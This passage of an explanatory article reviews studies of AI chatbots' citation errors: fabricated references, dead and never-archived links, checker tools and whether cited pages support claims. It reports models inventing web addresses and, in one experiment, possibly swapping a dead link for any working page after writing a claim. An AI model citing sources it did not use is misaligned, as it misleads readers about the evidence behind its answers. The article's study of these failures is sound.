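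Web search helps models name a paper's authors, but they still make mistakes. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on. The prompts supplied the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a full entry in BibTeX, a text format for references. The first author's surname was right in 90.7 percent of entries, although the prompt had supplied it, and all the surnames were right in 79.6 percent. When the first surname was right but the full list wasn't, the most common fault was leaving out coauthors. Some of the other entries had the right names but wrote an accent or a compound surname differently.

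The DOI was right in 75.5 percent of cases where the paper had one, and only 50.9 percent of entries were correct in every field. The models got 92.7 percent of fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026.

Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models revise their entries against records that a program retrieved from bibliographic databases. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. A person can get the same benefit by finding the paper and copying the citation from the publisher's page instead of correcting the chatbot's version field by field.

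### Software that checks references

Several programs now do these lookups automatically. Most split the reference into fields, search for the closest real paper, compare the fields and attach a label.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for checking references and a test collection. The program first looks for the reference among those it has already verified. If it finds nothing similar enough, it searches the web and compares the reference with the pages it retrieves. If the reference still doesn't match, the program searches Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sources. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, makes the final decision. CiteAudit's label "fake" also covers real papers cited with a substantial metadata error, because one inconsistent field is enough to fail the check.

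CiteAudit was right in 96.6 percent of cases on a generated test set, for which the researchers had deliberately altered real references. On references from actual manuscripts, it was right in 94.9 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 467 of those 3,356 references were fake, so a program that approved everything would have been right in 86 percent of cases. Overall accuracy is therefore less informative than separate figures for how many faulty references a program catches and how many real ones it wrongly flags.

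Results also differ between the test sets. GPT-5.2, which Shi and colleagues tested for comparison, wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 from manuscripts. The real references in the generated set came from clean bibliographic records, while references in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and typing errors. A checker's results on clean records may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will handle an ordinary bibliography.

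*Hallucination Detector*, by Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), evaluates a simpler tool on the website AtomGPT. It looks for the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search service, and calculates a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". The researchers tried it on 100 known fabrications from NeurIPS 2025 papers. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified".

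The formula gives most weight to the title, but the author match was much better for detecting fabrications. Every reference was fabricated, yet the average match was 62 for titles and 8 for authors. A reference with a perfect title match scores at least 60, so the tool will never label it "likely hallucinated", even if every author is wrong. The tool also substitutes the title score for any field it can't extract. Two of the missed fabrications had a perfect title match, an author match of 33.3 and no journal the tool could extract. They scored 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, so the tool classed them as verified.

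An ordinary chatbot can also check citations, as Ali and Elawady propose for student dissertations in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (October 2026). In response to one prompt, the chatbot states whether each work exists and gives a source and link for every "yes". In response to a second, it gives a verdict on each field of the reference. The examiner then checks whether a sample of the references supports the text.

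Ali and Elawady tested the first two stages on 100 references, including 10 they had made up and 10 whose details they had corrupted. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 invented references, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. With only 10 invented references, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70 percent. Ali and Elawady don't report how many corrupted references the models caught or how many real ones they wrongly flagged. The links are important to the method because Shi and colleagues found that chatbots don't reliably search even when the prompt tells them to.

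In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five other checkers in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, using 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were faulty. The table includes the checker that caught the most faulty references and the one that raised the fewest false alarms.

| Checker and test | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
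| CiteAudit, generated set | 2,428 of 2,500 (97%) | 136 of 3,586 (4%) |
| CiteAudit, manuscripts | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| AtomGPT, counting "partial" as caught | 94 of 100 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with staged prompts | 10 of 10 invented | Not reported |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

RefChecker and CiteAudit caught similar shares of the faulty references, but RefChecker wrongly flagged about half of the real ones. The tests used different references, so their results don't show which program is better. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors in their test partly to badly extracted text, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

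### Why half of the warnings may be false

Even a good checker can produce mostly false warnings when fabricated references are rare. For example, if 5 of the 100 references in a list are fabricated, a checker that catches 90 percent of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones will flag, on average, 4.5 fabricated references and 4.75 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
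|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Real | 4.75 | 90.25 | 95 |
| Total | 9.25 | 90.75 | 100 |

On average, 4.75 of the 9.25 warnings, or 51 percent, are about real references. The checker is unlikely to flag any given real reference, but there are 19 times as many real references as invented ones. If half the list were invented, the same checker would raise an average of 45 correct warnings and 2.5 false ones, so only about 5 percent of its warnings would be false.

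The checker is still useful because it reduces the list that needs a manual search from 100 references to about nine, and only about one in 180 of the references it passes is invented. But a warning should lead to a manual search rather than an accusation.

Real audits have had even higher shares of false warnings. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 contained fabricated information. Of those, 17 had real titles but at least some invented authors.

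In January 2026, an earlier version of İlter's paper reported that 17 percent of citations in the 50 survey papers failed to resolve. After a reader's question, İlter traced the 939 citations behind that figure and found that none was fabricated. At least 652 led to the cited work, and 208 matched no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. In many cases, the program had extracted a DOI together with the text that followed it in the PDF, so the resulting string did not resolve.

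The new audit took the references from the authors' source files and found that 13 of the 9,012 were fabricated. The old program had missed all 13. It is therefore safer to give a checker the original text of a chatbot's answer, with its links, than a PDF of the conversation.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search may reflect a gap in the index rather than a fabricated reference. İlter's program could not find 138 references even after a second search. A manual check found that 7 were fabricated, 57 were "grey literature" such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, and 56 were ordinary real works, 13 of which were missing from the indexes. Most of the rest were damaged entries for real works.

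Some kinds of work are easy to miss. Article indexes cover books and their chapters unevenly, so a library catalogue is a better place to look for them. Reports by governments and charities may exist only on the organisation's own site. *CiteRadar* (2026), a paper about a tool that uses OpenAlex, lists technical reports, small workshops and non-English proceedings among the gaps in that index. A chatbot may also translate a foreign title into English, in which case the checker should search for the original title or look through the author's publications.

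Technical problems can also make real papers look missing. Free indexes limit how many searches a program can make, and some tools treat a refused search as an empty result. İlter records such cases as "not checked" instead of "not found". Simple title searches cause many false alarms too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes another checking program, reports 1,334 warnings that references in 27 papers might not exist, mostly for references without DOIs that the program had looked up by title. The program's developers have since replaced that method.

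Chen and colleagues dealt with gaps in OpenAlex by having a model with web search look for other evidence when OpenAlex did not fully confirm a reference. Two experts agreed with 93 percent of the final labels in a sample of 200.

An index can also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Accented letters were a frequent cause, as when the surname Chesñevar became "Ches nevar". When a reference and an index list different authors, the best place to check is the first page of the paper.

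The strongest evidence of fabrication comes from checking what is at the location the reference gives. One reference in the computing education audit gave pages 974 to 980 of a 2023 conference volume, but Denny and colleagues found that no paper in that volume starts on page 974. A checker can do the same with a journal by opening the contents list for the cited volume. If a different article occupies those pages, the reference is wrong as written, and a search for the title then shows whether the paper was published elsewhere.

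## Opening the link and interpreting a dead one

Many web pages that chatbots cite are not in any scholarly index, so the link may be the only way to find them. A dead link to a journal article matters less, because the title search has usually found the article already.

### Checking one link

The procedure has five steps.

1. Request the page, by clicking the link or with a program.
2. Read the status code, a three-digit number that the server sends with its reply.
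3. If the page doesn't appear, try again in an ordinary browser, and once more later.
4. If it still fails, look up the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages.
5. Record the link as working, blocked, stale, never archived or unclear, with the date.

Somebody who clicks a link sees the page and can skip the code. Large studies use programs, which often see little except the code.

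| Reply | Usual meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server sent a page | Read it, as it may be the wrong page |
| 403 | The server refused access | Open the link in a browser |
| 404 | No page is available at this address | Look for an archived copy |
| 410 | The site has deleted the page | Look for an archived copy |
| 429 | The checker has sent too many requests | Wait and retry |
| 500 to 599 | The server has a fault or is overloaded | Retry later |
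| None | The site has gone, or the connection failed | Retry, then look for an archived copy |

A 403 error often means only that the site blocks automated requests. Academic publishers commonly do this, and the same link may open normally in a browser or lead to a paywall.

A 404 is more serious but doesn't prove that the page never existed. According to MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference page for web developers, a server may also send a 404 to hide a page from unauthorized users. The Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* assigns the code to hidden pages, addresses with no page, and addresses where it is unclear whether a page ever existed.

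Even a 200 status code can be misleading, because some sites report success when they answer a request for a missing page with an error message or their home page. Web developers call this a soft 404. A chatbot's page-reading tool can run into the same problem, and *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) calls these cases "silent fetch failures".

A 200 code can be misleading. In *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia*, Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022) retested 10,000 links that a Wikipedia maintenance program had marked as dead and without a usable archived copy. Of these, 1,650 returned a 200, but only 305 of those worked. Others led to advertising pages on abandoned sites or to unrelated material. The share of misleading 200s would be much lower among ordinary links, since every link in this sample had already failed once.

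Their test for a soft 404 is easy to do by hand. They replaced the last part of the address with 25 random characters and requested the new address. If it led to the same place or produced nearly identical text, they counted the original link as broken.

### How many links fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked links on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026). They used two collections of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, along with answers that other researchers had collected from 23 systems. The answers from the systems discussed here date from between 1 April and 13 May 2025, according to *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection.

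Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems. Their abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the figures for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems they left out.

A program requested each address and counted the link as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned any error code except 403. It then looked up the non-resolving addresses in the Wayback Machine. Rao and colleagues called a link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it did not. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method but advises reading the second label as "likely" hallucinated. "Never archived" is more accurate than either wording, because the lookup shows only that the archive returned no copy.

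| System | Links | Non-resolving | Never archived | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
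| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links did not resolve and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research had the highest rate of both. It gave about 113 links per report, of which about 21 did not resolve and 15 had no archived copy. OpenAI deep research gave about 41 links per report, of which about four did not resolve and one or two had no archived copy.

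The paper's data show that one deep research agent, Gemini, has a problem with invented addresses, and are only weak evidence about agents in general. The paper concludes that agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search because the pooled never-archived rates were 10.7 percent for agents and 4.8 percent for search models. But Gemini supplied 73 percent of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every search model except the two Claude models.

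The range also leaves out 13 of the 23 systems. For three of those, every link the researchers classified was "hallucinated", and the addresses suggested that the systems had not really searched. Some chatbots may therefore do much worse than 13 percent. But the answers were at least several weeks old, and possibly almost a year, when the researchers checked the links, so some links may have worked when the systems gave them.

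### What a stale link suggests about retrieval

The archive is unlikely to have saved a page at an invented address, so a stale link suggests that the address came from a real source, such as a search index that still lists dead pages. About 65 percent of the non-resolving links from OpenAI deep research were stale, and Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine retrieval.

A working link is stronger evidence that the page exists than that the model read it. The model may have seen only a summary or a cached copy, or remembered the address from training.

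The four OpenAI models at the other extreme together gave about 109 links that didn't resolve, and none had an archived copy. If these had been ordinary dead pages, the archive should have had copies of many of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models were producing addresses without taking them from search results, though they can't confirm this from outside the systems.

Another possibility is that the lookup failed. OpenAI's search models have often added a tracking tag such as "utm_source=openai" to the end of an address, and the archive may hold the page only under the untagged address. The paper doesn't mention removing such tags. When checking a link by hand, deleting everything from "utm_source" onwards before searching the archive can avoid this problem.

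### Real pages with no archived copy

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates "conservative lower bounds", meaning that the true rates should be at least as high. One of their reasons is sound. They did not count 403 replies as failures, but a site that blocks programs can return a 403 even for an invented address, so they probably missed some invented links.

They checked this by opening 600 unclassified links in an automated browser. Of the 383 that had returned a 403 error, only one was clearly dead. The paper describes the other 99.7 percent as live, but only 15.9 percent of the 383 displayed the page. Nearly all the rest led to a paywall or a blocking message, which shows that the site is running but not that a page exists at that address, so the number of invented links among them is unknown.

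Other errors raise the rates. A real page that disappears before anyone archives it counts as hallucinated. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote but lists it among the reasons the figures are lower bounds, even though it suggests they are too high.

Rao and colleagues' rule could mislabel many real pages as hallucinated. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up 5.4 million addresses of real pages that the Pew Research Center had collected for a study of the web between 2013 and 2023. It found that 26 percent of the pages were dead, including 16 percent that the Wayback Machine had saved and 10 percent that it had not. The rule would label the unsaved pages hallucinated, which is 38 percent of the dead ones.

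These figures allow a rough test. In the Pew sample, there were 10 unarchived dead pages for every 16 archived ones. OpenAI deep research had a stale rate of 6.6 percent, so the expected share of real but never-archived pages is

6.6% × 10/16 = 4.1%

The observed never-archived rate was 3.5 percent, so ordinary link rot could account for all of it. Link rot could also account for the full rates of the two Claude models. For Gemini deep research, the calculation gives 3.3 percent, which leaves about 10 of its 13.3 percentage points unexplained.

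This is only an illustration, because chatbots may cite pages that are better archived than Pew's sample, and the Internet Archive counted every error code as a dead page. But it is enough to show that the rates should not be described as lower bounds, since some errors raise them and others lower them. The evidence for invented addresses is much stronger for Gemini deep research than for OpenAI's agent.

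Fortune (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that 241 sites, including *The New York Times* and *USA Today*, now block the Internet Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. According to the Internet Archive, publishers worry that AI companies could take their articles from the archive. A real news story that goes offline in a few years may therefore have no archived copy.

An archive lookup can also miss a copy that exists. According to Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs*, an empty reply means the page is "not archived or currently not accessible". In the Wikipedia study, 11 percent of the supposedly unarchived links had a copy that the archive had recorded as a successful page. The maintenance program missed them because it stopped waiting for the archive's reply.

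Some never-archived addresses are slightly wrong versions of real ones. Among 1,982 Wikipedia links with no archived copy, Nyayachavadi and colleagues found 219 that differed by one character from exactly one archived address on the same site. One contained the English "may" where the real address had the French "mai". People made these mistakes, but a chatbot can also get one character wrong. Faulty extraction can also damage a link, as it damaged the DOIs in İlter's earlier audit.

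Before calling a link fabricated, a checker should repeat the archive lookup, then search the site and the wider web for the page's title. If the page is at a different address, the source is real but the link was wrong. Sites move pages and later redirect the old addresses, which is probably why most of the 305 Wikipedia links had started working again.

### Differences between fields

The second collection, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues gave these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with web search on, and asked for academic sources. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2 percent did not resolve. They don't report never-archived rates for this collection, so the range of 3 to 13 percent comes from DRBench alone.

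| Field | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Engineering and technology | 6.1% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

All three models did poorly in theology, but Claude accounts for most of the high overall rate in medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as guidelines change and health organisations rebuild their sites. That should affect all three models, so it can't easily explain why Claude's rate was more than three times Gemini's. The models may have received results from different sites or from search indexes of different ages.

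These percentages don't exactly match the links a reader sees, because Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the data that each company's search tool returned. For OpenAI, this was the longer list of sources consulted, not the inline citations, so GPT-5.1's average of 46 links per question is partly a count of search results. The percentages also depend on how the researchers treated Reddit, which supplied 18 percent of GPT-5.1's links and often refused automated checks. They counted all Reddit links as working after checking some by hand.

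### Having the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released *urlhealth*, a small program that a model can use while writing its answer. According to its page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, it labels a link "live" if the link returns a 200 status code. If the link returns a 404, the program looks for an archived copy and labels the link "dead" if it finds one or "likely hallucinated" if it doesn't. It labels any other result "unknown".

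The researchers gave the tool to the same three models on 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude and GPT-5.1 did this while searching, but Gemini checked its links in a separate step after writing, because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Live after | Unknown after |
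|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 78.0% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 20.2% |

The starting rates differ from those in the main study, which were 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1, 4.2 percent for Gemini and 9.4 percent for Claude. The experiment covered fewer questions and used urlhealth's narrower definition, which counts only a 404 as a failure. The narrower definition could explain Claude's lower rate, which suggests that many of Claude's failures in the main study were server errors or lost connections. It can't explain why the other two rates rose, because narrowing the definition can't add failures to the same set of links. The links must have differed, or the researchers must have counted them differently, as they did with Reddit.

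The results after correction are also inconsistent. In the paper's detailed breakdown, "dead" and "likely hallucinated" links together make up 2.4 percent for GPT-5.1, 0.7 percent for Gemini and 0.5 percent for Claude. The breakdown may include links that the models proposed and later removed, but that wouldn't explain why Claude's figure is lower than the 0.8 percent in the main results. All the figures are below 3 percent, so the tool probably helped a great deal, though how much it helped GPT-5.1 is uncertain.

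Between 10 and 20 percent of links stayed "unknown" because urlhealth classifies only two codes. When the researchers ran it on links collected without the correction step, 56 percent of the unknown results were 403s and 26 percent were 429s. Most of the rest were failed connections, and about half of the failed connections in the browser test were dead links. Asking for academic sources probably made the problem worse by steering the models towards publishers that block programs. A person with a browser and a library login could settle many of these cases.

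A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less. In an early trial, 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers were still not live, and 48 "hallucinated" links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. A warning doesn't supply a better address, so the model has to abandon the bad one and search again. Otherwise it will tend to produce the same address, which still looks like the most likely one.

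A "live" result shows only that the server returned something at that address on the day of the check. The page may be a soft 404, or it may have changed since the model's search. It may be a different work from the one named in the reference, or contain nothing about the claim. The tool would pass a link to an organisation's home page, whatever claim it was cited for.

Rao and colleagues report whether the final links in the correction experiment worked, but not whether the pages supported the answers, which limits what the experiment can show. A model that replaces a dead link may look for any working page on the same subject. If it has already written the claim, the new link is an inferred reference, and it gives readers less warning of a problem than the dead link would have.

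## Reading the source against the claim

Even when a citation has a working link to a real paper, someone has to read the paper to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### From an answer to a grade

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the answer into claim-citation pairs.
2. Find the passage in the source that comes closest to the claim.
3. Compare the passage with the claim on population, number, date, direction and strength.
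4. Decide whether the source supports the claim, partly supports it or does not support it.
5. Record the grade with the passage, its location and the reason for anything short of full support.

Splitting an answer into claims needs care because one sentence can hold several. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about cups made of glass or plastic, with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". Each source has to support only its own half. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so a checker replaces "it" or "the drug" with the name of the thing it refers to. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, tells its grader to treat the user's question as context but never as evidence. If the user asked about pregnant women, the answer doesn't have to repeat "pregnant" in every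 sentence.

A checker can find the passage by searching the page for the claim's number or rarest word. The checker should then read the whole paragraph, since the next sentence often limits the finding.

| Compare | Typical mismatch |
|---|---|
| Population | The source studied hospital patients, and the claim covers everyone |
| Number | The figure is right but counts something else |
| Date | The claim presents an old figure as current |
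| Direction | The source found no difference, or the opposite |
| Strength | The source reports a link, and the claim states a cause |

The three grades are fairly standard. Liu and colleagues say a source fully supports a statement if it backs all the information in it, and partially supports it if it backs some of the information but other parts are missing or contradictory. A source that backs none of the information gives no support.

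Researchers have written more detailed rules for hard cases, usually as instructions to a model judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, grades the citation separately from the truth of the claim, so a citation with a low grade keeps it even if a second source confirms the claim. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. In *Verifiable by Construction*, one contradicted point outweighs all the points the source supports, and a judge that can't decide between two grades picks the lower one. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, a claim that the source supports in part and contradicts in part could count as partly supported, so it helps to note any contradiction next to the grade.

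Two sources can also support a claim together. Suppose an answer says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites two pages, one for each benefit. In an example much like this, Liu and colleagues grade each page as partial support and the sentence as fully supported.

### One source and four claims

In an invented example, a chatbot states that daily walking cuts falls among older people by 30 percent, and cites a trial. In the trial, researchers randomly assigned half of 412 women over 75 in Norwegian care homes to a supervised walk three times a week for a year. The walkers averaged 1.4 falls each that year, 30 percent fewer than the average of 2.0 among the others. But 48 percent of the walkers fell at least once, compared with 51 percent of the others.

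The number and direction match, and a randomised trial can justify the word "cuts". But the trial studied women in care homes who took three supervised walks a week, while the claim is about "older people" walking daily. The source therefore partly supports the claim, and small changes to the wording would change that grade.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Among women over 75 in care homes, three supervised walks a week reduced falls by 30 percent | Supports | Every detail matches |
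| Daily walking cuts falls among older people by 30 percent | Partly supports | The claim is broader than the trial |
| Walking cuts the number of older people who fall by 30 percent | Does not support | The share of women who fell hardly changed |
| Walking prevents hip fractures | Does not support | The trial did not count fractures |

The third claim is the easiest to approve by mistake. Searching the page for "30 percent" finds the figure in a sentence about falls, and only a careful reader will notice that it refers to the number of falls in the trial, while the claim is about the number of people who fell.

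### When an abstract is not enough

Many checkers see only the abstract, because the full article is behind a paywall. An abstract can settle whether the source supports the claim if it gives all the details in the claim, or if it shows that the paper is about something else. It often can't settle claims about side effects, subgroups, secondary outcomes or definitions. In the walking example, the third claim would look sound if the abstract reported 30 percent fewer falls and the share of women who fell appeared only in a table inside the article.

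If the abstract doesn't mention a detail, the right record is "cannot tell from the abstract", not "does not support". Agreement with an abstract is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an abstract has little room to explain a finding's limits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) advises human authors to read the papers they cite and not to quote from abstracts of original articles.

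### Identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) used unanswered biomedical research questions to test on a large scale whether cited sources support the claims. Three openly available models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, worked on the questions with ten biomedical search tools, including PubMed and a registry of clinical trials. Each model could search and reason for up to ten rounds before answering.

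Together the models produced 4,863 citations, and only 0.7 percent of the identifiers did not resolve. Jeong had a model read the title and abstract behind each working identifier and grade them against the claim. The main judge was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under test. Because a model might judge its own work poorly, Jeong repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.7.

| Finding | Share | Number of citations |
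|---|---|---|
| Identifier does not resolve | 0.7% | About 35 of 4,863 |
| No support, judged by GLM-5.1 | 15.9% | About 739 of 4,649 |
| Partial support, judged by GLM-5.1 | 46.7% | About 2,171 of 4,649 |
| No support, judged by Opus 4.7 | 10.6% | About 503 of 4,745 |
| Partial support, judged by Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | Not stated |

Jeong reports 15.9 percent for no support and, soon after, 28.1 percent for partial support, but these figures come from different judges and should not be added. GLM-5.1 rated 37.4 percent of citations as fully supporting their claims, while Opus 4.7 rated about 61 percent that way. The judges differed by only about five points on the share of citations that gave no support.

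In one answer, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy remained at about 91 percent and cited PMID 34407296, the identifier for an eye-disease study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial in its text. The fault is closer to a metadata error than to a misreading, since a reader who searched for the trial by name might find good support for the claim.

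This example also suggests that the 0.7 percent is a poor measure of how many citations are made up. Made-up PMIDs usually resolve, so some citations that Jeong counts as real but unsupported may have PMIDs that the model wrote from memory. This could also explain a separate result about model-written reference answers to the questions. Nearly all their PMIDs resolved, but about 74 percent of the roughly 360 citations that Jeong checked did not support their claims.

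The pooled rates mostly describe DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72 percent of the citations that GLM-5.1 judged.

| Model | Citations judged by GLM-5.1 | No support, GLM-5.1 judge | No support, Opus 4.7 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

GLM-5.1's rate is based on only 97 citations, but both judges put the model last by a wide margin. GLM-5.1 showed no sign here of favouring its own citations.

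An early mistake in the study shows why the answer must be split properly. A software fault left about 11 percent of the extracted claims as fragments of references, with no statement to check. The judge marked these as unsupported by default. Jeong then extracted the claims again and repeated the grading.

Jeong also had 149 citations graded against the full text, and 16.1 percent gave the claim no support. That is close to the result from abstracts, but the sample is small, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The test can't show how many individual grades would change if the judge read every paper in full.

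### Working links with unsupported claims

Deep research agents that search the open web have a similar problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) gave 14 models web search and 130 research queries. A program split each report into sentences, paired them with their links, and tested whether each link opened. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts.

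The table shows seven of the 11 proprietary models, including the best and worst on support, and one of the three openly available ones.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
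| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (openly available) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than 94 percent of the links from each of the 11 proprietary models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of each model's claims. The share of working links did not predict the share of supported claims. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of working links among the 11 but one of the lowest support rates. The three openly available models produced a report with citations for only 17 to 40 percent of queries.

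These results look far worse than Jeong's 15.9 percent, but much of the difference comes from the grading. The PwC judge graded each pair pass or fail, and failed it if the page contradicted the facts, left them out or left the judge uncertain. Many partly supported claims would therefore fail. If Jeong's partial grades also counted as failures, the failure rate would be about 39 percent under Opus 4.7 and 63 percent under GLM-5.1. Failure rates for the proprietary models in the PwC study range from 23 to 61 percent. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study graded partial support.

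The main comparison may also rest on fewer queries than the 130 the description suggests. Onweller and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a valid report for 83.3 percent of queries. No whole number out of 130 gives that percentage, but 25 out of 30 does, and all 14 success rates fit 30 queries per model. Onweller and colleagues don't explain this. With so few queries, differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

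### Does more searching make citations worse?

In a second test, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (searches and page readings) two of the models were allowed to make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
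| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy "drops by approximately 42% on average". This figure is in percentage points. It is the mean of a 61.9-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point drop for Opus 4.6, and it isn't close to either. As a share of starting accuracy, GPT-5.4 lost 79 percent and Opus 4.6 lost 28 percent.

Opus 4.6's curve declined gradually and levelled off after 50 calls. GPT-5.4's fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, about 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150.

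Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more material to combine makes more mistakes about which source contains which fact. That is plausible, but the number of calls can also change what the model writes. A model limited to two calls will probably write a short report with a few prominent facts, while one that makes 150 can write a longer report with detailed figures and comparisons, which are harder to support. Separating the two explanations would require claims of similar difficulty at every search depth.

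The way the program forms pairs could produce the same pattern. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to all the earlier sentences that have no link of their own. In a five-sentence paragraph with one link at the end, the source has to support all five sentences, even though the link may belong only to the last. If longer reports contain more such paragraphs, their scores will fall even if their citations are just as accurate. The relevance score would stay high, as it did in this test, because the first four sentences would usually be on the same topic as the source.

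The starting percentages, at two calls, may also be unreliable. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations at each depth, and these percentages could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus 4.6. If the samples were that small, changing one or two verdicts would noticeably change the size of the fall.

Citations in GPT-5.4's deepest reports were much less likely to pass than those in its shortest ones. Whatever the cause, readers of long reports still have reason for caution. This doesn't show that chatbots should search less, because the test didn't measure whether the longer reports were more complete or more often true.

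### Earlier studies of citation support

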